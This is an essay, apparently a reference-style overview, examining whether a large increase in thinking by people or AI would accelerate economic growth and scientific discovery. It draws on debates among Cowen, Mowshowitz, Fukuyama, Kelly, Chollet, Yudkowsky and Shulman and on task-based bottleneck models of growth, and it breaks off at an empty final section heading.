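# "Intelligence denialism": would more thinking make much difference to economic and scientific progress?

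## The label and the claims behind it

"Intelligence denialism" is a critics' name for the view that more thinking, whether by people or by machines, would do little to speed up economic growth or scientific discovery. The view matters now because AI companies are building machines to supply thinking in bulk. That supply should speed up growth and discovery a great deal if they are mostly held back by a shortage of thinking, but even a brilliant machine might barely change the pace if the main shortage is of something else, such as laboratories, energy, data or official permission. Estimates of the effect on growth differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because people are answering different questions.

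The name goes back to a podcast interview in January 2024, when Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen what GPT-6 and GPT-7, then future OpenAI models, might be like. Cowen doubted that one could "just turn up the dial on smarts" and get a model that reconciles general relativity with quantum mechanics, two physics theories that don't fit together. He said that some such problems may have no answer and that "maybe the universe isn't that legible". The following month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published long notes on the interview and read this remark as "superintelligence denialism".

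In the passage that the economist Joy Buchanan reproduces, Mowshowitz took Cowen to be saying that intelligence cannot go far beyond the level of a smart human, except perhaps in "literal clock speed". He linked this to Cowen's opinion that very intelligent people are overrated. His charge was therefore mainly about a limit on how intelligent a mind can get. Dropping "super" from the label widens the charge to the value of thinking in general, including ordinary thinking by more people.

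Buchanan did not accept that reading and took Cowen literally, as suggesting that the universe may not be legible to our kind of intelligence. She also passed on a YouTube commenter's explanation that there may be endless ways to combine the two theories, and that physicists lack the data to choose among them. If minds top out near the human level, nobody can build a much cleverer machine. If the universe is illegible, somebody might build one and still get no answer. If data are missing, the machine might help by designing the instrument that collects them. About a minute after the disputed remark, Cowen told Patel that networks of AIs would be "super productive", though human behavior, law and regulation would still hold them back. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that more intelligence does nothing.

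Cowen never took up the label. His short Marginal Revolution post, *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), calls the critique "very long, very detailed, and very good" without addressing the charge. Nobody else seems to have adopted the label either, which is unsurprising. "Denialism" ordinarily means refusing to accept a settled fact, such as the link between HIV and AIDS. Any claim about what a vast increase in thinking would do is a forecast, and calling doubts about it "denialism" treats it as settled. People accused of "AI denialism" object on the same ground. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) describes that term as a smear on thoughtful critics, and the linguist Emily Bender's *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) calls it an attempt to dismiss opponents of AI "out of hand".

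People also make this charge without using the label. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) mocks a small-town chess player, Mr. Humman, who is sure that he and the town's real champion belong to the same top tier. Critics of such satire could reply that nobody serious thinks like Mr. Humman, and that claim is worth checking carefully.

### Whether AI can think, and what thinking adds

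A person might believe that AI will never do the work of a good scientist, but that a million more good scientists would transform the world. Another might accept that AI already outthinks most scientists but expect little to come of it. The two are often grouped together, though the label could apply only to the second.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk sorts "AI denialism" into three kinds of article: those saying that AI is incompetent, those saying that it merely matches patterns without understanding, and those saying that its economic impact will be small. The first two are about the machine, so only the third bears on the value of thinking, and Mounk's answer to it is mostly about timing. He says that AI now rivals skilled doctors at many diagnostic tasks, but that strict regulation and the profession's interests have kept medical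 practice much as it was. He doubts that these barriers can hold forever. An economist who expects slow change for the same reasons would differ from Mounk mainly in tone.

Events in 2026 have made the difference between these questions clearer. Noahpinion, economist Noah Smith's newsletter, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, at a time when productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. The disproof is strong evidence that AI can do difficult thinking, while the productivity figures are much weaker evidence about what that thinking adds or how long the effect takes to show.

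### Four claims on one scale

*Cognitive input* here means the amount of useful thinking that goes into a task. Claims about a large increase in cognitive input fall roughly into four groups. In the table, the economy would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year.

| Claim | Effect of a large increase in cognitive input | Growth per year | Years for income to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-gain claim | Growth and discovery stay about where they are | 2 percent | 35 |
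| Small-gain claim | Yearly growth rises by something like half a percentage point | 2.5 percent | 28 |
| Delay claim | The effect is large in the end but takes decades to arrive | Near 2 percent for a long time, then much more | About 35 at first, far fewer later |
| Large-gain claim | The pace of growth or discovery multiplies within years | For example, 10 percent | 7 |

The last column follows from compounding. Each year's growth applies to a total that includes earlier growth, so at 2 percent a year, 100 becomes 102 after one year and 104.04 after two. Over 35 years, 2 percent growth doubles income and 10 percent growth multiplies it by 28. Some forecasters go further and speak of *explosive growth*, about ten times faster than today's. This usually means 20 to 30 percent a year or more, which would double income in less than four years.

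The claim that the gain would be small is also less dismissive than it sounds, because growth compounds. After a century, an economy growing at 2.5 percent a year is about 63 percent richer than one growing at 2 percent. Someone who predicts an extra half point of growth is predicting a very important technology, so "denialist" is an odd label for them.

People easily confuse a higher *level* of output with a higher *growth rate*. Suppose AI raises an economy's productivity once by 10 percent, so that output jumps from 100 to 110, and growth then returns to 2 percent a year. A second economy starts at 100 and gets no jump, but grows at 2.5 percent a year from then on. It catches up after about twenty years, and after fifty its output is 344, against 296 for the first. A forecast that AI will raise output by some percentage by a given date is therefore incomplete without a forecast of growth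 after that date.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who find that output might be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over the fourteen years from 2026, the 2040 figure comes to a little under 0.3 percentage points a year, which looks like the small-gain claim or even less. With the later explosion included, the forecast is the delay claim with a very long delay. The two claims differ in the eventual outcome, or in the mechanism that is supposed to produce it, but they predict nearly the same statistics for the first few decades, so ordinary growth figures from that period can't show which is right.

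More thinking may also affect discovery and growth by different amounts. Pure mathematics, for example, could speed up enormously and leave national income almost unchanged for years. An author's position is only clear once we know which of the two the author means.

### Marginal return and total factor productivity

The dispute is about the *marginal return* to intelligence: the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. Nobody in this debate thinks intelligence is worthless. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows the idea from economics in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and proposes that people get used to asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten single-seat planes and six pilots, a seventh pilot puts one more plane in the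 air. If it already has ten pilots, an eleventh adds almost nothing, because planes are now the *bottleneck*, the scarce input that limits the result however much the others grow. If the air force buys five more planes, the eleventh pilot becomes valuable again.

Pilots can be indispensable even when an extra pilot would be useless, so we cannot tell what more intelligence would achieve from a list of what it has already achieved. The marginal return also depends on the rest of the situation, including the number of planes. It can change when somebody relieves the bottleneck, and extra thinking might be used to find a way to do so.

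Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who works on AI, and the economist Ioana Marinescu give the skeptical version of this idea a neutral name, "intelligence saturation". In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they argue that the returns to intelligence level off because production also needs physical things. Better teaching materials help a class, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a room where children can learn. A cook can follow a better recipe, but they know of no recipe that dramatically increases the pleasure of eating.

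*Total factor productivity* measures output per combined unit of labor and capital. Suppose a workshop's ten people and ten machines make 100 chairs a week. If the owner doubles the people and machines and gets 200 chairs, total factor productivity stays the same. If a better layout lets the original ten people and ten machines make 110 chairs, it rises by 10 percent. Economists usually use it to gauge technological progress, but it is a rough measure because they calculate it as the part of output growth that growth in the measured inputs does not account for.

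With AI, a low forecast for total factor productivity does not necessarily imply a low forecast for growth. Data centers are capital, so an economy that builds a great many of them and runs AI workers on them could produce far more while its total factor productivity rose only modestly.

### More minds, better minds, faster minds

Cognitive input can grow through more minds, better minds, or faster minds, and most of the rhetoric on both sides blurs these together. Amodei's picture of powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", combines all three: millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

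More intelligence could mean faster minds, more minds or better minds, and each kind of increase runs into a different obstacle. Suppose a biologist has to wait a week for cells to grow. A mind that runs fifty times faster would do a week's thinking in under three and a half hours, but it would still have to wait for the cells. A million additional minds could plan a million experiments, but they would need dishes and incubators to run them. A better mind might see that only one of the experiments is worth running. In mathematics, which doesn't depend on growing cells, the fast mind may not have to wait at all.

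The best-known recent argument for a ceiling on the gains from better minds comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. As Smith recounts in Noahpinion, Chollet suggested in March 2026 that raising intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimal value, so there is little left to gain once it is close to that value. Smith thinks this might be true, but that huge productivity gains could follow anyway, because the birth rate limits the supply of human minds, while anyone with the money can build another data center and run more AI workers in parallel. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city. Chollet says people can already get most of a machine's speed and memory by using external tools. That answers an argument about speed and memory better than one about numbers, since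 tools don't increase the number of people.

The same distinction applies to evidence. Kording and Marinescu support their case with research suggesting that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, which concerns better minds within the human range, and research suggesting that additional scientists contribute less and less, which concerns more minds. Neither is much evidence about a mind that thinks fifty times faster, because researchers have never had such a person to study.

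### What would make the position real

Intelligence denialism is a position, and more than an insult, only if identifiable people hold it. Besides Chollet, Smith suggests the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the investor Clifford Sosin. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many areas, such as election forecasting, human performance is already close to the limit that chance imposes, but their argument is about particular kinds of task. Sosin calls the arrival of superintelligence "kind of incremental", but he also writes that AI "will clearly reshape the economy". These are reasons to expect less than the enthusiasts do, but they fall well short of the no-gain claim. Amodei rejects that claim as "extreme", along with the claim that superior intelligence would transform the world within days.

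A real position must also hold if AI works. Someone who expects slow growth because the models will disappoint is making a forecast about the models rather than a claim about the value of thinking. Kording and Marinescu's argument meets this requirement. They let AI replace people in every task that can be done without a body, and in one simulation they double the stock of AI every six months. The return to additional AI still levels off, because they assume that physical and intellectual work complement each other. They acknowledge that the result changes if one can readily replace the other.

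Finally, the claim must be one that evidence could count against. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) offers a start by tying the acceleration of any research field to the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Since these can differ between fields, a skeptic about cancer research and an optimist about software might both be right. Evidence against the no-gain claim would be a field that clearly sped up after a large addition of thinking and little else. The large-gain claim would be weakened if highly capable AI had been plentiful for years and not much had changed. Amodei usefully names a period, five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. The delay claim is the hardest to test because it fits any number of years without visible change, so anyone who holds it should give either a date or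 an account of what we should see changing in the meantime.

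## The view that intelligence is not the scarce input

The fullest defense of this view comes from Cowen, in another interview with Patel in January 2025 and in an essay the following month, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He writes in the essay that none of his views rest on pessimism about AI models. He expects the models to be very good, but doubts that they can quickly do much for an economy that is short of other things. Mowshowitz wrote that he could make sense of the interview only by supposing that AI progress would fizzle out, a reading that the essay rules out.

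### When the other inputs run short

Cowen told Patel that if production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes plentiful, the other four "become a lot more binding". Amodei's example of an air force with too many pilots makes the same point, but Cowen adds that the problem gets worse as the AI gets better. He repeated the argument to *The Economist* that summer, listing energy, data, "human stupidity", regulation and sluggish institutions as possible constraints. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* reproduces the passage.

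Cowen's example in the essay is medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs no faster, approvals will limit how quickly new drugs reach patients. He extends the argument with economists' O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the worst performer sets the level of the whole team. A basketball team with four superb defenders and one bad one will keep conceding baskets, because the bad defender's opponent can keep taking open shots. Cowen expects people to become the bad defenders on mixed teams of people and AIs. He tells readers that they aren't smart enough to notice directly how much better a future OpenAI model, o5, would be than o3, so most of the extra intelligence would be wasted when it had to work with them.

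A company can take people out of a task once AI can do all of it, just as a basketball coach can bench a bad defender. Cowen allows for this by exempting "specialized calculations" that need no human partner. How much of the argument holds depends on how much work comes to fit that exemption.

Cowen thinks ten billion extra brilliant, conscientious workers would barely matter. This is at least consistent with thinking that modest reforms, for example to the National Institutes of Health, could raise growth noticeably, as people at the conference where he and Patel were speaking believed. Patel thought the two claims contradicted each other, but both can be true if institutions are the bottleneck, because a small improvement to the scarce input then does more than a huge increase in the plentiful one.

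Mowshowitz's objection is harder to dismiss. He suggested calling Cowen's reasoning the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the lump of labor fallacy, which is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a newcomer takes is lost to somebody else. In fact, newcomers also spend money, and people find new things for them to do. The equivalent mistake about intelligence would be to think that the world has a fixed number of problems worth thinking about, and that AI would soon run out of them.

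Cowen argues that the value of extra thinking falls as thinking becomes plentiful, which economists believe of nearly every input, but that value can still be high. His treatment of the other inputs is easier to criticize. People get more energy partly by designing better reactors, more data partly by designing better instruments, and sometimes better regulation by working out what is wrong with the old rules. If more intelligence can increase the supply of the inputs that limit its usefulness, that supply isn't fixed. When Patel raised a similar point, Cowen answered that most places won't build nuclear power and that even the encouraging projects could take ten years or more. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about politics and construction, which his general argument about five inputs doesn't establish.

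### Clean water

Cowen's simplest example is that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, though he told Patel that "the intelligence required for that is not scarce." He thinks rich countries also leave problems unsolved for reasons other than a lack of intelligence, and do so more often than people there like to believe.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to an engineer from a leading AI firm who had suggested that machines with human-level general intelligence would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionized workers at the water authority fear that automation will take their jobs, shop owners don't want their streets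 torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Some cities also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and will use violence against anyone who interferes. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming them".

The example of piped water shows that people can know how to do something and still be far from getting it done. But it has two weaknesses as evidence about intelligence in general. The technology is old, so ignorance of it is unlikely to be what still keeps a city from having piped water. The example also comes from a biased sample, the problems we already know how to solve but still have. Someone who picked Alzheimer's disease instead would get the opposite impression, because nobody knows how to cure it.

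Fukuyama also says that cities lack "an implementation plan", and making plans is a kind of thinking. Someone has to work out how to compensate the workers, schedule the digging so that shops can stay open, and borrow the money on terms the minister can accept. A city might also bypass the utility if someone invented a purifier cheap enough for every household. None of this would stop the water mafia from obstructing the work. Still, a lot of patient, competent thinking would help with several of the obstacles, and a poor city may be short of people who can do it even if the world as a whole is not.

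Fukuyama generalizes from the water case to the whole economy, where he says the binding constraint is "simply not insufficient intelligence". He supports this by observing that humanity has more cognitive ability today than at any time in history. This is weak evidence, because humanity also uses more energy than ever, and energy is still widely considered a bottleneck.

He also argues that growth of 10 percent a year would soon exhaust land, water and energy. If so, these limits would apply to growth from any cause. But the limit on energy, at least, is far above current use. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced the leaders of AI companies, compares the roughly 10 trillion watts people now use with the 200,000 trillion or so that reach the top of the atmosphere as sunlight.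 Capturing 5 or 10 percent of that sunlight would give each person about a million watts, compared with the thousands each uses now.

Fukuyama grants that AI may be transformative and bring "huge productivity gains", citing robotaxis as an example. But he rejects the idea that the economy will grow 10, 15 or 20 percent a year. He gives no figure of his own, though he rules out the large-gain claim and his view falls somewhere between the small-gain and delay claims.

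### Bundles of traits

Patel then cited a calculation by Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen. The American labor force is about 164 million people. If one in a thousand is a genius, the country has 164,000 geniuses to share among all its industries, which would help explain why it leaves advanced chipmaking to Taiwan. Patel asked what would happen with a thousand times as many, and whether any company would say that it couldn't grow faster with a thousand more copies of its best employee.

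Cowen disagreed with Tabarrok's post. He pointed to the low wage returns to IQ and attributed great success to a bundle of traits. Very successful people, he said, score eight or nine out of ten in eight or nine areas, perhaps eleven and a half in one, and are also very determined. In his view, the scarce input is the whole bundle, and intelligence is one part of it.

Intelligence can still be important even if success also requires many other traits. Imagine that success takes eight traits, including intelligence, and that one person in ten has each trait, independently of the others. Then only one person in 100 million has all eight. If a machine could supply intelligence to everyone who lacked it, ten times as many people would have all eight. For the effect to be small, Cowen must also assume that people with the other seven traits are usually intelligent already. That is plausible for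 company founders, but less obviously so for scientists.

Patel objected that AI could supply the rest of the bundle. It would be more conscientious than any person, work around the clock, and write the best report the Food and Drug Administration had ever seen. Cowen largely agreed: "They'll be smart and they'll be conscientious, that I strongly believe." The scarcity of good bundles could then no longer do much to support his argument, so he was left with what he called the bundles "interacting with the rest of the world". His example was a committee at a mid-tier state university meeting to plan the use of AI in the curriculum. He said the committee would produce a report, and that the report would not be the bottleneck.

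Later in the interview, Cowen named courage as a very scarce input to decisions. He thinks founder-run companies need less of it because it is hard to tell a founder no. An AI might correctly recommend a bold change, but someone with authority would still have to order it and face the people who hate it. When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen answered "Humans" and pointed at the audience.

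### Doubling the world's population

If more minds mean more growth, an economy with more people should grow faster. Chad Jones, whose forecast with Christopher Tonetti appeared above, is known for models in which people produce ideas and ideas produce growth. Patel said Jones's model predicts explosive growth if the population is large enough. Cowen called it "far too much a one-factor model".

Patel then asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled tomorrow. Cowen's view was clearly that it might not make "a noticeable difference" to the growth rate, although the transcript prints that line under Patel's name. Cowen added, "Yeah, I'm not sure," but he did think that energy use would probably double over time.

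Energy use probably couldn't double without a great deal of extra production. If output also doubled over twenty years, that alone would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which people would notice. Cowen may have been thinking of income per person, which need not rise when twice as many people produce twice as much. That is a reasonable concern when the extra workers are human, but it matters less when they are AIs, because their output goes to people and doesn't have to support a second population.

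Cowen also argued from history that the number of people in the world with real purchasing power has increased enormously, yet most fields became less innovative until about four years before the interview. Renaissance Florence had perhaps 60,000 inhabitants, counting the surrounding countryside, and made art that people still treasure. He concluded that the quality of the best people and institutions matters more than the number of people. But Florence is one town picked in hindsight from a great many. A world with ten times as many towns would have more chances to produce a Florence, so the example fits Jones's view about as well as Cowen's.

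Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of today's people could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, and explained that growing and shrinking are "oddly asymmetric". Companies that shrink too much often implode, while companies that grow don't improve in proportion. This is a good account of what a sudden collapse would do, but it doesn't cover a world that had never held more than 800 million people. If that world would also be poorer and less technologically advanced than ours, then extra people have brought large gains in the past, and Cowen would need to explain why those gains have now stopped. Falling returns could explain it, but only if they fall fast enough, and he doesn't say how quickly they fall.

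### Half a point for forty years

Cowen told Patel that AI would raise growth by about half a percentage point a year. He said people wouldn't much notice it in any given year, but over thirty or forty years it would "transform the entire world". In the essay he calls the figure "very much a guess".

His estimate of an extra half percentage point of annual growth matches the small-gain claim, but his description of the outcome is closer to the delay claim, and the two don't fit together very well. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent for forty years ends up about 22 percent richer than one that grows at 2 percent. That is a large gain, but few people would call it a transformed world. Perhaps he is thinking of benefits that national income measures poorly. He gives the example of a drug that arrives in ten years instead of twenty, and the people who live longer because of it gain far more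 than the price of the pills. If so, his half-point estimate understates what he expects from AI, and critics who treat it as his whole view have misread him.

Cowen defends the low figure partly by citing the slow spread of earlier inventions and partly by pointing to how steady growth has been. North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet he finds few years in which growth was very far from 2 percent. He admits that he can't model this well, and he advises anyone else who can't explain it to be wary of forecasts far from 2 percent. Patel objected that China grew at around 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per person. It is easier to catch up with countries that have already worked out what to do than to move ahead of them, so China's growth shows that factories and cities can multiply at that speed, but not that new ideas can arrive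 faster.

Cowen hasn't changed his mind since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a keynote he gave in New York in May 2026, in which "human bottlenecks" limit the effect to a rise from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. He had already said in the interview that AI had progressed faster than he expected. Keeping the same forecast is consistent with his view, because if people are the bottleneck, a better model shouldn't change it much. But it is unclear what an AI would have to do for him to raise it.

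For comparison, the economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, credits the spread of broadband internet with about one percentage point of American growth in the late 1990s. Cowen predicts half of that in any one year, but for far longer. Coyle criticizes this kind of forecast because nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more it will help people produce, and few examine what the extra production will be *for*. On her account, growth comes from satisfying wants, so demand might also run short. Her argument mainly weakens the large-gain claim. It applies less to the prospect of AI curing diseases, since nobody doubts the demand for cures.

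### Thinking without experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He imagined that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects runaway technological progress by about then. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the next day. He was mocking a scenario in which such a machine takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and orders proteins by email that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices.

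Kelly's term "thinkism" means the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Greater intelligence also wouldn't speed up the biological processes being studied. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), also on The Technium, he responds to the suggestion that a machine could simulate the experiment. A simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and someone then has to check whether the omission mattered, which takes as long as the real process.

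Fukuyama makes a similar argument about manufacturing, where a designer tries something, fails and modifies the design. He thinks no amount of superintelligence will be "sufficient" to simulate how material objects behave. But even an imperfect simulation can be useful, for example by ruling out nine of every ten prototypes before anyone builds them.

The collider example is also too strong. Einstein arrived at general relativity largely by thinking about facts physicists already had, and astronomers confirmed it afterwards. Protein folding, which Kelly's scenario-writers expected their machine to solve in a few hours, is a mixed case. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins very well, and it learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. The experiments were indispensable, as Kelly would say, but their results contained far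 more information than people had extracted from them.

Kelly makes the delay claim, although he is sometimes taken for a thorough skeptic. He expects AI to have a very large effect, but not overnight. He writes in the Technium essay that AI will "certainly" accelerate discovery significantly, and that by the end of the century it will have remade everything in our lives. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) expected cheap, powerful AI to be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification.

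### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet's 2026 argument about making the ball rounder concerns how good a mind can get, while his earlier essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), is about what a mind can do by itself. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

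Chollet says that our environment, rather than our brains, is now the bottleneck. He regards a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read, and accomplished little that we'd recognize as genius. Improving the brain alone is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without speeding up anything around it.

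Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of the world but denies that it must need a lot. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go after playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games. The example counts against the claim that a mind can only develop inside a culture, but less strongly against the claim that it needs experience of the world. A program can generate its own practice games because Go has complete rules, but nobody can generate reliable clinical results that way.

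He also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't have ruled out humans. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger system, yet humans, their relatives, developed brains that took them to the moon. Chollet could answer that culture took them there. But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or do science, so the brain must have been a bottleneck for them, even if it isn't the only bottleneck for us.

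Chollet also appealed to mathematics. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance across *all* possible problems, and he took this to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies with an example about coin tosses. Under a rule that goes back to Laplace, someone who has seen M heads and N tails should assign a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) to heads on the next toss, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, the rule does no better than guessing, since for every sequence that continues as it began there's another that doesn't. But in a world with patterns, such as one where some coins are biased, the rule beats guessing because it uses past tosses to improve its predictions. We live in a world with patterns, so one mind can be much more general than another in every way that matters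 in practice.

The claim in Chollet's essay that bears most directly on growth is that civilization has long been improving itself, that its progress has been roughly linear, and that better brains "will not qualitatively affect it". Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially. That refutes the claim that progress is linear, but not the more important claim about better brains, because steady growth of 2 percent a year is also exponential, and Chollet might say that better brains would merely sustain it. Yudkowsky answers this with a thought experiment. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers but no new laboratory experiments, he guesses that their progress would speed up about fifty times. The figure is only a guess, but it is hard to believe that there would be no speedup at all.

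Of the writers discussed here, Chollet in 2017 came closest to the no-gain claim, though even he didn't quite hold it. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that one can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", and that after each improvement another part of the system becomes the bottleneck. Cowen makes the same argument, which allows for some gain from each improvement.

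### What nobody can predict

Some limits come from the world itself and would constrain any mind. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors compared research to fishing in 2017, in a line that *The Economist* quoted beside Cowen's. They wrote that AI may help the fishermen, but it can't change "what is in the pond". Weather forecasting has a calculable limit of this kind.

The weather is *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences today grow into large differences later. If errors in a forecast double every day, halving the initial error makes the forecast last one day longer. If halving the error takes sixteen times as much computing, because the model needs a grid twice as fine in each of three dimensions and time steps half as long, then a trillion times as much computing would allow ten halvings and add ten days to the forecast. Real forecasting is messier than this, and more computing doesn't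 help much without better initial measurements, but it is still true that multiplying the computing adds only a few days at a time.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Shulman how much better a brain a hundred times the size of ours could be at foreseeing events decades ahead in such a chaotic world, even if it had absorbed everything people know. If politics, markets and wars are as hard to predict far ahead as the weather, great intelligence may not improve foresight much, and a machine's long-range plans would fail about as often as ours do.

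Shulman agreed about the weather. He thought that even an economy a trillion times larger might extend local forecasts by only a week or so. But he said that hardly anything in his case for rapid growth depended on foresight. Japan has a far bigger economy than Singapore because it has many more people doing similar things in similar factories and offices, not because the Japanese are better at predicting the future. Machines that could do what skilled people do now could multiply in the same way, and each new batch would add its own output. The machines would have to reach the top of the human range for this, but not exceed it.

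This seems right, though limited in scope, and it suggests that people overrate prediction as a use of intelligence. An engineer who has no idea whether it will rain next month can still build a good drain. The limit on forecasting is a serious objection to the idea of an AI that plans the next fifty years in detail, but hardly one to Shulman's large-gain claim.

It does, however, bring back Cowen's argument in another form. Copying Japan takes land, steel, energy and building permits as well as workers, and computers have multiplied for decades without any such effect on the economy. Shulman says this is because computers took over only arithmetic and a few other tasks, and a billion times more arithmetic wasn't worth a billion times as much while everything else stayed scarce. Historically, he says, each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15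 percent. He expects that to rise toward a full doubling as machines learn to do the rest of the work, because machines that can do every job wouldn't leave some jobs short of workers.

Cowen compares AI to "some Star Trek technology" that has landed in the backyard, which people must now learn to combine with everything else they do. He doesn't think it is like a new worker, and he writes that it partly resembles new capital and a rise in productivity without being quite like either. If he is right, the gains from each advance in AI will be limited by whatever people haven't yet rearranged. Shulman's view implies that the machines will eventually do this rearranging too.

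## The economic model of bottlenecks

Cowen and Shulman disagree about how far machines can substitute for everything else production needs. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, and use it to model what happens when machines do some tasks almost for free while people still do the rest.

### Tasks that can't replace each other

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly people shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. If butter becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to margarine and bakers cut their ratio of butter to margarine by 3 percent, the elasticity between the two is 3. The elasticity between flour and ovens is close to zero, because a baker whose only oven is busy can't make more bread by buying cheap flour. When the elasticity is above one, enough of a plentiful input can make up for a shortage of the scarce one. When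 it is below one, the scarce input increasingly limits output as the plentiful one grows.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to tasks. (The Joneses are Chad, Tonetti's co-author, and Benjamin, who wrote the 2025 paper on AI in research.) In their model, the economy needs a great many tasks to produce its output. A worker can do one unit of any task, and once firms have automated a task, one unit of capital, such as a machine, can do it instead. Leaving out a term for the general level of technology, output is

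Y = [average of Xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, Xᵢ is how much of task *i* gets done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume that σ is below one, which makes ρ negative. As machines do more of a task, its term in the average shrinks toward zero. The task then no longer limits output, and doing even more of it adds almost nothing. The tasks that still limit output are called *weak links*. The model is a mathematical version of the O-ring argument in Cowen's essay.

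With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula is the same as the one for average speed. Someone who drives half a route at 30 miles an hour and the other half at 60 averages 40. Even if the second half took no time, the average would be only 60, twice the speed of the first half.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. This pattern, called *Baumol's cost disease*, follows from the formula. In a competitive market, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output, so the relative price of two tasks is (X₁/X₂)^(ρ−1). Multiplying this by the ratio of their quantities gives the ratio of spending, (X₁/X₂)^ρ. Since ρ is negative, people spend relatively less on whatever becomes plentiful.

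Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and people spend equal amounts on a machine task and a human task. If the machine task becomes ten times as plentiful relative to the human one, its relative price falls to a hundredth of what it was. Its share of total spending then falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, a tenth of the human task's share.

This slows growth, because total growth is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If the machine task grows by 10 percent a year and the human task by 1 percent, the economy first grows at 5.5 percent. After about 27 years, output of the machine task has grown tenfold relative to the human task, and the economy grows at only 1.8 percent, even though the machine task is still growing by 10 percent a year.

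Firms can offset the cost disease by automating more tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as the automated share approaches 100 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year eventually produces growth of about 2 percent. This may be why growth has been so steady through a century and a half of major advances in machinery. It also means that AI raises the growth rate for long only if firms automate a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than they did before.

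### Making half of all tasks free

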